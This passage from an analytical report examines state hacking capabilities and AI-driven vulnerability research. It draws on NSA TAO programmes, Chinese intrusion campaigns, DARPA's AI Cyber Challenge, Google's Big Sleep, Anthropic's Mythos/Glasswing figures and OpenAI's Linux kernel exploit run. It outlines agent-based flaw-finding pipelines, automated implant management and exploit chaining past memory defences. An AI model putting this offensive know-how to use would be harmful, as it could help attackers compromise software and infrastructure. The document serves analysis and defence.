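Tools were also expensive. The exhibit's lines add up to about $328 million for "Deployable Tools", half of the total, and about $161 million for operations. But operations had 1,093 of the 1,870 posts, and the exhibit lists no pay for the military ones, so the $161 million understates what operations cost. The tools money covered implants as well as exploits, and outsiders can't separate the two. The exhibit lists the $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities as an increase on the previous year, so the NSA probably spent more than that on purchases in total.

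### Positions on cables and in the post

Some kinds of access depend on where a state can put its equipment and people. QUANTUM, the NSA's family of systems for injecting traffic, is the best-documented example. Analysts first entered an identifier for the target, such as an email address or a browser cookie, and sensors on internet cables scanned for it. When the target tried to open a web page, an NSA server tried to reply before the real site did. If the NSA's reply arrived first, it sent the target's browser to another NSA server, which installed an implant through a security hole in the browser.

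Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) cites an internal NSA presentation that lists success rates of up to 80% for certain QUANTUM missions, compared with less than 1% for spam emails. Another document lists a rate of more than 50% for attacks that imitated LinkedIn. The article does not explain whether these rates are per attempt or per target, and the people who ran the system had an interest in praising it. Still, the gap is large, and the NSA needed a browser exploit with either method, so most of the improvement must have come from its access to network traffic, which let it choose when to attack and try again.

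GCHQ used the method against engineers at Belgacom, a Belgian telecoms company, then moved from their computers into the company's network. It kept access from at least 2010 until the company found the intrusion in 2013.

QUANTUM has probably lost much of its power since then. It works best when the sensors can read the traffic, and most websites now encrypt theirs. Even in 2013, the NSA could not use it against people on Google's services, though GCHQ apparently could.

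The NSA also intercepted hardware in transit. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers or routers to a secret site, installed implants that would call back to the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. The article ranks these operations among TAO's most productive because they placed access points in hard targets in advance. One implant called back only after several months.

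A leaked slide from the NSA (2013) shows how many people one such interception could require. Analysts traced an order to a vendor in China, and TAO broke into the computers of important support staff. Other NSA staff drafted urgent cables to overseas stations and foreign partners, then changed their working hours to match the field team's. An AI model could help trace the order and write the cables, but a person would still have to open the package.

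### How did TURBINE manage implants?

By 2009 the NSA had identified its own staff as the limit on growth. In a slide that The Intercept (2014) published, the agency complained that human "drivers" prevented large-scale exploitation, partly because each tended to work within a familiar environment and miss the bigger picture. Its answer was TURBINE, a system for controlling implants in groups. The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware* explains how the parts fitted together:

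1. An operator asks for a result, such as all details about a certain application, without having to know where each computer keeps the relevant files.
2. A component called the Expert System decides which tools each implant should have and applies the rules for using them.
3. Command modules pass these decisions to the right group of implants, with no person relaying the orders between the NSA's classified network and the less protected one outside it.
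4. The implants send back data. Sensors called TURMOIL, on the cables, recognise it in passing traffic and forward it to the NSA.
5. The same sensors alert TURBINE when a target goes online, and TURBINE can launch a QUANTUM attack within a fraction of a second.

Another NSA slide, *Automation*, describes how staff could define a mission once and run it on everything TAO held under TURBINE's control, which would free operators for "higher-order tasks". TURBINE was working in some form by July 2010, and the 2013 budget included $67.6 million for the wider programme it belonged to. The NSA hoped to manage "potentially millions" of implants. No published document shows that it reached that number, and GENIE's target for 2013 was below 100,000.

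An expert system is an old type of AI program that applies rules written by people. TURBINE could run thousands of implants because its designers had decided in advance what each should do in the situations they expected. If an implant met an unfamiliar security product, the system could apply a general rule, do nothing, or leave the problem to an operator. An AI agent that plans could examine the product, look up how it works, and choose a step that nobody had written a rule for.

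An agency can test a scripted rule on its own machines before using it on a target, and a supervisor can approve it once for every later use. An agent may improvise a step that runs for the first time inside the target's network, where a mistake can expose the operation. Agencies will most likely use scripts for routine collection and agents for the cases that TURBINE would have left to people, which is where the NSA was short of labour.

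### Chinese groups inside American networks

The Snowden files describe access from the intruder's side. For Chinese operations, the best public evidence comes from the victims and from Western agencies.

#### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the industry's name for a Chinese state group that enters infrastructure networks and mostly stays quiet. In February 2024, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA and the FBI reported that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. The group typically got in through known or unknown flaws in internet-facing devices, then used stolen passwords and the network's own administration tools. This approach, which practitioners call living off the land, leaves little malware for defenders to find.

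At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving between servers. They returned to the same organisations over several years to check that their access still worked. The agencies concluded that the targets had little value for espionage and that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. US officials still take this view of Chinese groups. In October 2026, Chris Butera of CISA said the groups were embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing", as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026) reports.

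There is strong evidence that the group had access for five years, but it is less certain what the group could do with it. The group has not caused any publicly known disruption, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its footholds lead to equipment that controls pumps or power, or whether its operators know enough to damage that equipment.

#### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, broke into telecoms companies to spy. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American carriers among its victims. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and been active in 80 countries. The group took large numbers of call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. It also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which China could use to learn whom American investigators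 were watching.

Salt Typhoon did this largely with N-days. In an August 2025 advisory, agencies from 13 countries said the group had considerable success with publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that they had not observed it using a zero-day. Cisco's researchers found that the intruders had stayed in one network for more than three years. The campaign is the strongest case for Joyce's argument because it combined a very valuable target, long access and old exploits.

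#### The October 2026 advisory

On 8 October 2026, agencies from seven countries published an advisory on Chinese government-linked groups that combine automated and hands-on methods. The advisory concerns Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that holds government contracts and helps these groups. Their methods match those of Flax Typhoon, another state-linked group. Victims included organizations in government, manufacturing, health care and information technology (NSA, 2026).

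The company's scanner, MicroScan, had been in use since 2017 and contained more than 1,300 scripts that test for particular weaknesses, according to iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools*. Much of the other scanning software was free and public, which suggested to the agencies that the groups look for the more vulnerable targets. In one example from Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), the company scanned two Taiwanese universities, one in August 2022 and the other in March 2023, and intruders broke into both soon afterwards. The intruders installed ordinary VPN software, which gave them an encrypted way back in.

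The intruders used automation again at the end of the operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China’s Integrity Technology Group* lists tools for guessing passwords in bulk and for continuously copying email from compromised accounts. The intruders also ran a web application that let third parties read the stolen mail. People seem to have done much of the work in between, including breaking in and extracting administrators' credentials.

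The automation in these accounts consists of scripts, and the NSA's announcement does not mention AI. The advisory therefore shows how state-linked groups divided the work before agents were good enough to take over the middle part, where an agent would save them the most labour.

### Do organisation and time matter more than tools?

Smeets argues in his book *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a state becomes a cyber power by building an organisation, and that acquiring tools is the easier part. His evidence is that at least 40 states have cyber commands but only a few actively conduct operations. Nakayama's review *No shortcuts* (2023) lists Smeets's examples of these active states as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

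The 2017 leaks were an accidental test of this argument. The two states that used the NSA's Windows exploits most destructively, North Korea and Russia, already had experienced hacking units, and no new cyber power emerged from the release. But criminals used the exploits widely, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Tools on their own are worth more to criminals than to spies, because a criminal can make money from any vulnerable machine, while a spy needs a particular one.

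The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that even good organisations often achieve little because improving a cyber operation's speed, the intensity of its effects, or the attacker's control over them tends to worsen the other two. Attackers need time to learn how an unfamiliar system works, and if they hurry, it may react in ways they didn't expect. More damaging effects usually require deeper access to better-protected machines, which takes longer and raises the risk of discovery.

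Russia's operations against Ukraine are his main evidence. In December 2015, Sandworm cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, after at least six months inside the companies' networks. A year later, an attack on a substation used more advanced malware but blacked out part of Kyiv for only about an hour, and the component aimed at Siemens relays failed. NotPetya had enormous effects because it spread automatically, but its operators lost control of it, and it even hit Russian companies.

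A state that already holds network access has done the time-consuming work in advance. Volt Typhoon's operators spent years inside networks so that China could, in principle, act within hours. The best reason to value existing access highly is that a rival who starts on the day of a crisis would have to give up intensity or control to catch up.

The trade-off applies mainly to sabotage. Salt Typhoon had plenty of time and needed no dramatic effect, so it could put control first.

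### Does AI make the labour cheap?

Smeets and Maschmeyer both draw on evidence from a time when people did the work, so their conclusions may not hold for AI agents. Smeets considers skilled staff the most important ingredient, and much of the delay Maschmeyer describes is time that staff spend reading configurations, manuals and stolen documents. AI agents can do some of this work at low cost. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign.

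The NSA's own records show that it left about 60,000 compromised machines unused in 2011. If the main reason was a shortage of operators' time, AI agents that could do the operators' work would have multiplied what the agency gained from its existing access, without any new exploits. States that already hold many footholds would probably benefit most from such agents. But some of the unused machines were surely duplicates or of no interest, and AI would also have to speed up the analysis of the extra data collected.

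Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec writes in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that most intrusions begin with phishing, stolen credentials or known vulnerabilities, and that the sophisticated work usually comes after the attacker is in. He expects models like Mythos to shorten the path from a first foothold to deeper control, but not to remove the constraints specific to each target or the value of human skill. Elze is writing about ordinary companies and mostly about criminals, but his point probably applies more strongly to hard targets, where those constraints are greater. Joshua Saxe, cited in attacksurfaceai's *Cyber Superstorms*, argues that using a new exploit in an operation takes much more skill and infrastructure than finding the flaw.

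How much AI weakens the two arguments depends on how intruders spend their months inside a network. Cheaper labour shortens the time they spend working, but some of the time is spent waiting for an administrator to log in, for an intercepted router to reach its destination and connect back to the attackers, or for a quiet hour to copy files. More computing power does not make any of these happen sooner. An agent that tries to save time by testing more machines at once also produces more traffic for defenders to notice, which is the trade-off Maschmeyer describes.

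AI could still ease the trade-off. An attacker who needed a year to reach a certain intensity with good control might need only three months, though no public data can yet confirm or refute such a figure for a hard target. Of Smeets's five ingredients, AI can replace some of the people and help make exploits and tools. It does much less for physical infrastructure, such as sensors on foreign cables, or for the agreements with allies and legal authority that put those sensors there. A newcomer with good agents may therefore come close to an established agency against ordinary networks but remain far behind against the hardest ones.

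### How do states lose access?

A patch does not evict an intruder, so access ends in other ways, most directly when somebody notices it. The network-recording company Endace (2017) quotes Joyce as saying that one of his "worst nightmares" is a separate tap that records all traffic on a network, with someone paying attention to what it shows. GENIE's operators altered the logs on machines they had entered, so a defender who relied on those logs could miss the intrusion. A recording made on a separate device is harder for an intruder to change.

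Public exposure can cut off a whole method of access at once. After journalists published photographs of NSA staff opening a Cisco box, Cisco began shipping some equipment to fake addresses, as Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) reports. An NSA operation against Mexico's public security ministry appears to have run for years until Der Spiegel revealed it in October 2013.

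Governments also seize the infrastructure that intruders work through, with less lasting results. In September 2024 the United States took down Integrity Technology Group's network of more than 200,000 hijacked consumer devices, and in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned the company. But the company's phishing tool was running in March 2026. In October the FBI seized seven domains that served the company's tools. The seizure cut some links to victims but did not by itself clean their networks.

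States lose some access when owners replace routers, change passwords or move to new systems, which is why the NSA wanted implants that could survive an upgrade. An agency may also give up access on purpose. The NSA could set its VALIDATOR implant to delete itself after a certain time, and an agency that uses its access to wipe data or cut power normally reveals to the victim where to look.

Nobody has published survival estimates for footholds like those for zero-days. Known footholds have lasted from months to more than five years, but these include only intrusions that someone eventually discovered. AI could shorten these times because a defender can now have an agent study network traffic all day. Recording traffic has long been affordable, but few organisations could pay people to do that analysis.

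## How well does AI find unknown software flaws?

The public record on AI is much fuller for finding flaws than for the other three yardsticks, partly because an AI agent can search a copy of a program for flaws overnight, while a state may need years to build up access to a foreign network. Most of that record comes from a government contest and the laboratories' own reports. The best outside checks come from the maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone can read), who have to deal with whatever the models find.

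### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. In the semifinal a year earlier, competing systems found 37% and patched 25%.

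The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. These are better evidence about unknown flaws than the 54 planted ones, because the maintainers' testing had missed them. The maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time as the systems found it.

All the teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique in which one program feeds another huge numbers of partly random inputs and records which ones crash it. A fuzzer is fast, but it doesn't understand the code. If a program accepts only files with a valid header, it rejects nearly every random file immediately, so the fuzzer rarely tests the code behind that check.

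*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest based on the teams' code and the organisers' records, describes two ways the teams used models to help find flaws. In the first, the model supports the fuzzer. The model reads the code, works out what kind of input the program expects, and writes a short script that generates suitable starting inputs. When the fuzzer gets stuck at a check, the model writes an input that passes it. In the second, the model searches for flaws itself. It lists suspicious places in the code, discards the unlikely ones and tries to write an input that triggers each remaining flaw. Even a failed attempt can help, because the fuzzer can use it as a new starting point. Five of the seven teams used both methods, and the other two used models only to support fuzzing.

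Both methods end by automatically running the program on the input. If the program crashes or otherwise misbehaves, the flaw is real. Heelan considers this kind of check, which is quick and takes few resources, necessary for getting more results from more computing power.

The contest was easier than an attacker's search in several ways. The planted flaws had not survived years of testing and review, as the flaws left in mature software have. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data. Thirty of the 63 planted flaws were in recent code changes that the systems had been told to inspect, and none of those changes was longer than 1,407 lines. The teams also received the source code and ready-made entry points for testing it.

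The scoring rewarded defence. A patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, with fewer points for late submissions and penalties for inaccurate ones. An exploit earned nothing beyond the points for proving the flaw. A team that wanted to win therefore put its effort into patches, so its score is a poor guide to how well the same people could build a system for attack. They could skip the patching and search harder for flaws, but they would also have to turn crashes into control of a machine.

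DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, was closer to offence because its systems wrote exploits against their opponents' programs. But the organisers wrote those programs for the contest, to run on a special operating system, and the teams had no large language models. The 2025 final used real software, so it is more relevant to what attackers and defenders face now.

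### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, to look for unknown flaws in real software. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) dates the agent's first real-world find, a memory error in the widely used database engine SQLite, to November 2024.

In July 2025 Google announced a more surprising result, also in SQLite. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* quotes the company as saying that the flaw was "only known to threat actors". If so, an AI agent had found a zero-day that somebody already held and was preparing to use. But Google Cloud says the agent worked with the company's threat analysts, who may have known roughly where the attackers were looking. That would have made the search much easier. Google declined to explain how it found the flaw, according to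 SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

The following month Google announced 20 more flaws in open-source programs. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the agent found and reproduced all of them without human intervention.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Big Sleep and a related AI tool check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May alone, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Another agent, which the Chrome security team built around Google's Gemini model, found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the isolated process that runs a web page could have used the flaw to trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

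Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google doesn't say how many of these its own agents found. Outsiders also sent in far more reports than before, many presumably with the help of AI. The Chrome team still finds fuzzing especially good at catching flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

### How did Claude Mythos Preview search?

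Carlini and colleagues describe the simple procedure Anthropic's researchers used to test Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it gave up or wrote a report with an input that demonstrated the flaw.

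The researchers assigned each of the hundreds of parallel runs a different file to keep them from finding the same flaw. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, so that the search could start with the highest-rated files, such as those that handle data from the internet. Finally, another copy of the model read each report and filtered out problems that were real but trivial.

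The researchers concentrated on memory errors, like the overlong name in the first section's example, partly because a standard tool detects them reliably when the program runs. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that accepts the wrong person, have no such automatic test, so the high accuracy the laboratory reported for memory errors may not apply to logic flaws.

The oldest flaw the model found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw dated from 1998 and lay in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. Two small mistakes, harmless in ordinary use, together let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts TCP connections. Finding it is stronger evidence of skill than finding any planted flaw, because people who care a great deal about security had overlooked it for 27 years. But an intelligence agency would have little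 use for it, because a crash gives no access and alerts the owner.

The researchers ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer measure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The searches also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, each cost roughly $500, and this flaw was the most serious. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that processes video for many major services, cost about $10,000. They found several important flaws, as well as a 16-year-old one that fuzzers had missed and that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit.

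### What does the disclosure ledger count?

When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations early access so they could fix their own software. Anthropic scanned open-source projects. It publishes a dashboard of running totals and a ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The latest totals are for 2 November 2026 and cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

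| Count | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes and suspected flaws, before anyone checked them |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real (94.2%) |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 directly |
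| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that the maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that the maintainer then fixed |

The 94.2% rate does not show that about 36,000 of the 37,966 findings are real vulnerabilities. It covers only the reviewed findings, which are not a random sample because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the code in question.

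Three of the totals fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, reviewed the ledger's 7,349 entries. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. If duplicates were as common among all 37,966 candidates, about 29,000 would remain, with false alarms still included.

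Not all the reported findings had been confirmed, because Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for everything, and these may include false positives. The firms had not passed on about 4,100 confirmed findings, some because they were duplicates and others because nobody had had time to report them. In October Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) points out that this relieves Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the work to the maintainers.

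#### Why are so few flaws patched?

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. That number is uncertain because VulnCheck found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed on the date the dashboard showed 629. In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons why more had not been patched: many reports were still within the usual 90 days that makers get to fix a flaw before it is published, some makers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers could not keep up. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

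The first reason should have mattered less by November, but Anthropic added most of the ledger's entries after August, so many reports may still have been recent. Overload seems the best explanation for the rest. A company can fix its own code without having to persuade a volunteer maintainer to do it, and Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable, generally available model. Until a flaw is patched, anyone else who finds it can exploit it, so the number of patches is a better measure of improved security than the number of candidate flaws.

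#### The partners' figures

The ledger leaves out flaws found by Anthropic's partners, who found far more. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that only 33 organisations found these, and that over 9,300 patches had been released, including those for Anthropic's own findings. Companies probably count vulnerabilities differently, and most of the flaws are not public, so the total is less informative than individual cases. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

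#### How serious are the flaws?

Anthropic's early checks suggested that the model rated severity accurately. Hired experts chose exactly the model's rating for 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They considered 91% to be real flaws, but only 62% to be high or critical.

Maintainers were harsher still on Claude's severity ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical. In any case, perhaps half of the flaws that Claude rates as serious are less serious than its rating suggests,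 and an agency looking for flaws to exploit would have to sort through them too.

### The curl test

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's account came from curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was promised access to Mythos Preview but eventually accepted having someone else run the scan. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that the report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from an analysis of 178,000 lines of code. After a few hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug.

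Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, but he considered AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional ones. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. They had already found the easy flaws by the time Mythos Preview was run on the code.

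Epoch AI drew a similar lesson in June, suggesting that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would otherwise have found in curl. This may be true, but many flaws remained. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, including one that dated from 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Other researchers and other AI tools found most of them. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Tag Archives*. Some were probably introduced after the May scan, but that scan must have missed many that were already in the code.

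A single scan is therefore weak evidence, both about the model that ran it and about the software. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) describes a later comparison that supports this. The security firm Echo ran three newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3, on the same three open-source projects with the same procedure. After removing repeats and false alarms, it had 121 potential issues. Only one appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one. Some of those 100 may yet prove false, in which case these counts overstate the difference between the models. Even so, none of the three came close to finding everything.

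Curl also shows that an attacker may gain little from a large number of flaws. Its last high-severity vulnerability was published in October 2023, and all those since have been of low or medium severity. SecurityWeek notes that nobody has publicly reported a successful attack using any curl flaw. Anthropic's new scanner sent the project 45 reports in the autumn. By 6 November, the curl team had assessed 34 of them and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg calls the findings more or less trivial because they mostly concern problems that no user has ever run into.

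### Better models or bigger budgets?

Published vulnerabilities rose sharply in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase alone doesn't show how much was due to the new model's capability and how much to greater spending, because Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in free use. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

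Epoch AI knew of no good benchmark for discovery alone. The closest thing is a test in which Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. This suggests that Mythos Preview found at least twice as many flaws per attempt. But a run of a stronger model may cost more, and many crashes have no security value, so the gain per dollar could be smaller.

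Google has taken the opposite approach with a smaller, specialised model. ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) describes a system that calls the model several times and merges the results into one report, which reduces the need for larger, more expensive models. The model found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. If many attempts with a cheaper model can replace a few with an expensive one, access to the best model matters less for finding flaws than the publicity around Mythos implied.

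Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models. He thought there was something "fishy" about Anthropic's figures and objected to the company's refusal to release the details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and outsiders can now use the ledger to check some findings after the disclosure period ends. His complaint still applies to most of the total, because more than 30,000 candidates have no entry in the ledger. But he would need the same missing data to show that Mythos is no better. Epoch AI takes a more defensible view. It credits Mythos Preview with fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, but leaves open how much better it is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The maintainers' later ratings cast some doubt on the severity claim.

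### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined whether AI-found flaws had made attacks more common. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from a Berkeley research project, which gave him 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI. VulnCheck's record of flaws used in real attacks included 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. He concluded that the danger had been overhyped and that its effect so far was "real but modest".

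The 1.3% exploitation rate is good evidence that the surge in reports had not caused a surge in attacks by the middle of 2026, but much weaker evidence about what AI can do for an attacker. Nearly everyone on such a list was trying to get the flaw fixed, and a maker who learns of a flaw before attackers do can prepare a patch, so a successful defensive programme would produce a low rate. Criminals and intelligence agencies that find a flaw with AI don't ask for a CVE record. Their finds would appear among the 1,061 only if somebody caught them and worked out that they had used AI.

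Garrity warned that evidence of exploitation often emerges months or years after publication, and Glasswing had begun only in April. In his November update, two of the 442 flaws linked to Anthropic had been exploited, an even lower share. Attackers have also become quicker, with the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

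The US vulnerability database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI for the surge. Published flaws grew by 45% over the previous half-year, while known exploited ones grew by only 10%. These totals far exceed the dozens of zero-days that Healey estimated the US government held in 2016, but agencies choose flaws for their usefulness against particular targets. Nobody has counted how many of the AI-found flaws would be useful in this way.

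### Newer models and the cost of a flaw

The largest documented search took place in mid-October 2026, when OpenAI used a new model specialised in security to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most cloud servers and all Android phones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. Some agents first identified the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the total. Others searched that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on a test machine and succeeded with 1,724, or 75%, in another 30 hours.

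The agents then built exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which would give an attacker who already had an ordinary account full control of the machine. Within ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of these flaws and had provisional patches for 43 more. They had better material to work from than Glasswing's early reports provided, because the agents had also drafted a patch for every flaw. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* adds that the same model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, all since patched.

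Finding so many flaws in one of the world's most closely watched programs is hard to reconcile with the idea that only neglected code still has flaws to find. Stenberg's experience with OpenAI's models was less dramatic. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably using those models, and raised 22 issues. When Stenberg wrote *Daniel's week* (2026), the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. The kernel is much larger than curl, with more than 40 million lines of code compared with fewer than 200,000.

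AI can help people find flaws in less polished software without money or skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites. Attackers target this kind of software. Website management systems, mostly through WordPress add-ons, accounted for a third of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026.

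The published costs cover very different kinds of work:

| Search | Cost of computing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | About $152 per contest task | 54 planted and 18 real flaws |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | Under $20,000 | One serious crash and several dozen other findings |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, 2026 | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, 2026 | $1,213,430 | 1,724 reproduced flaws, 948 of them with exploits |

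The $152 is the average cost per contest task, not per flaw found. Each team could spend up to $135,000 on computing and models. The Linux run cost about $700 per reproduced flaw, including the work on exploits. Both Mythos Preview searches probably also cost hundreds of dollars per finding.

These sums don't include staff time. Google's staff used to spend between five and 30 minutes or more on each report about Chrome, and by May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports about curl. Attackers can avoid much of this work because they don't have to write advisories, negotiate with maintainers or check every finding. They can pick only the few flaws that suit their target.

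A few hundred dollars is far less than the $160,000 or so that Williams received for each stolen component. But he sold parts of working tools built by a professional team, while most of the flaws that AI has found have not yet been developed beyond a report.

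## Can AI turn flaws into working exploits?

The number of flaws AI models find is a poor guide to how many working exploits they can build. A bug report usually includes an input that crashes the program, but an attacker needs much more than a crash to take control. Models have also not improved equally at finding flaws and exploiting them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its general-purpose model Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but was still far behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them.

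### Why is a crash not yet a weapon?

In the first section's example, an overlong name spilled into neighbouring memory. An attacker wants the extra characters to overwrite the address of the instruction the program will run next, but modern systems have defences against this. A stack canary is a secret value stored next to that address, and the program stops if the value has changed. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads code and data at different places each time, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. A sandbox confines the program, so an attacker who takes it over can reach little else.

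Carlini and colleagues give an example of a chain that gets past such defences in the Linux kernel. An attacker may have a flaw that lets them write anywhere in memory, but randomisation hides where the important data is. A second flaw lets them read memory and work out the layout. Together, the two flaws can give the attacker full control.

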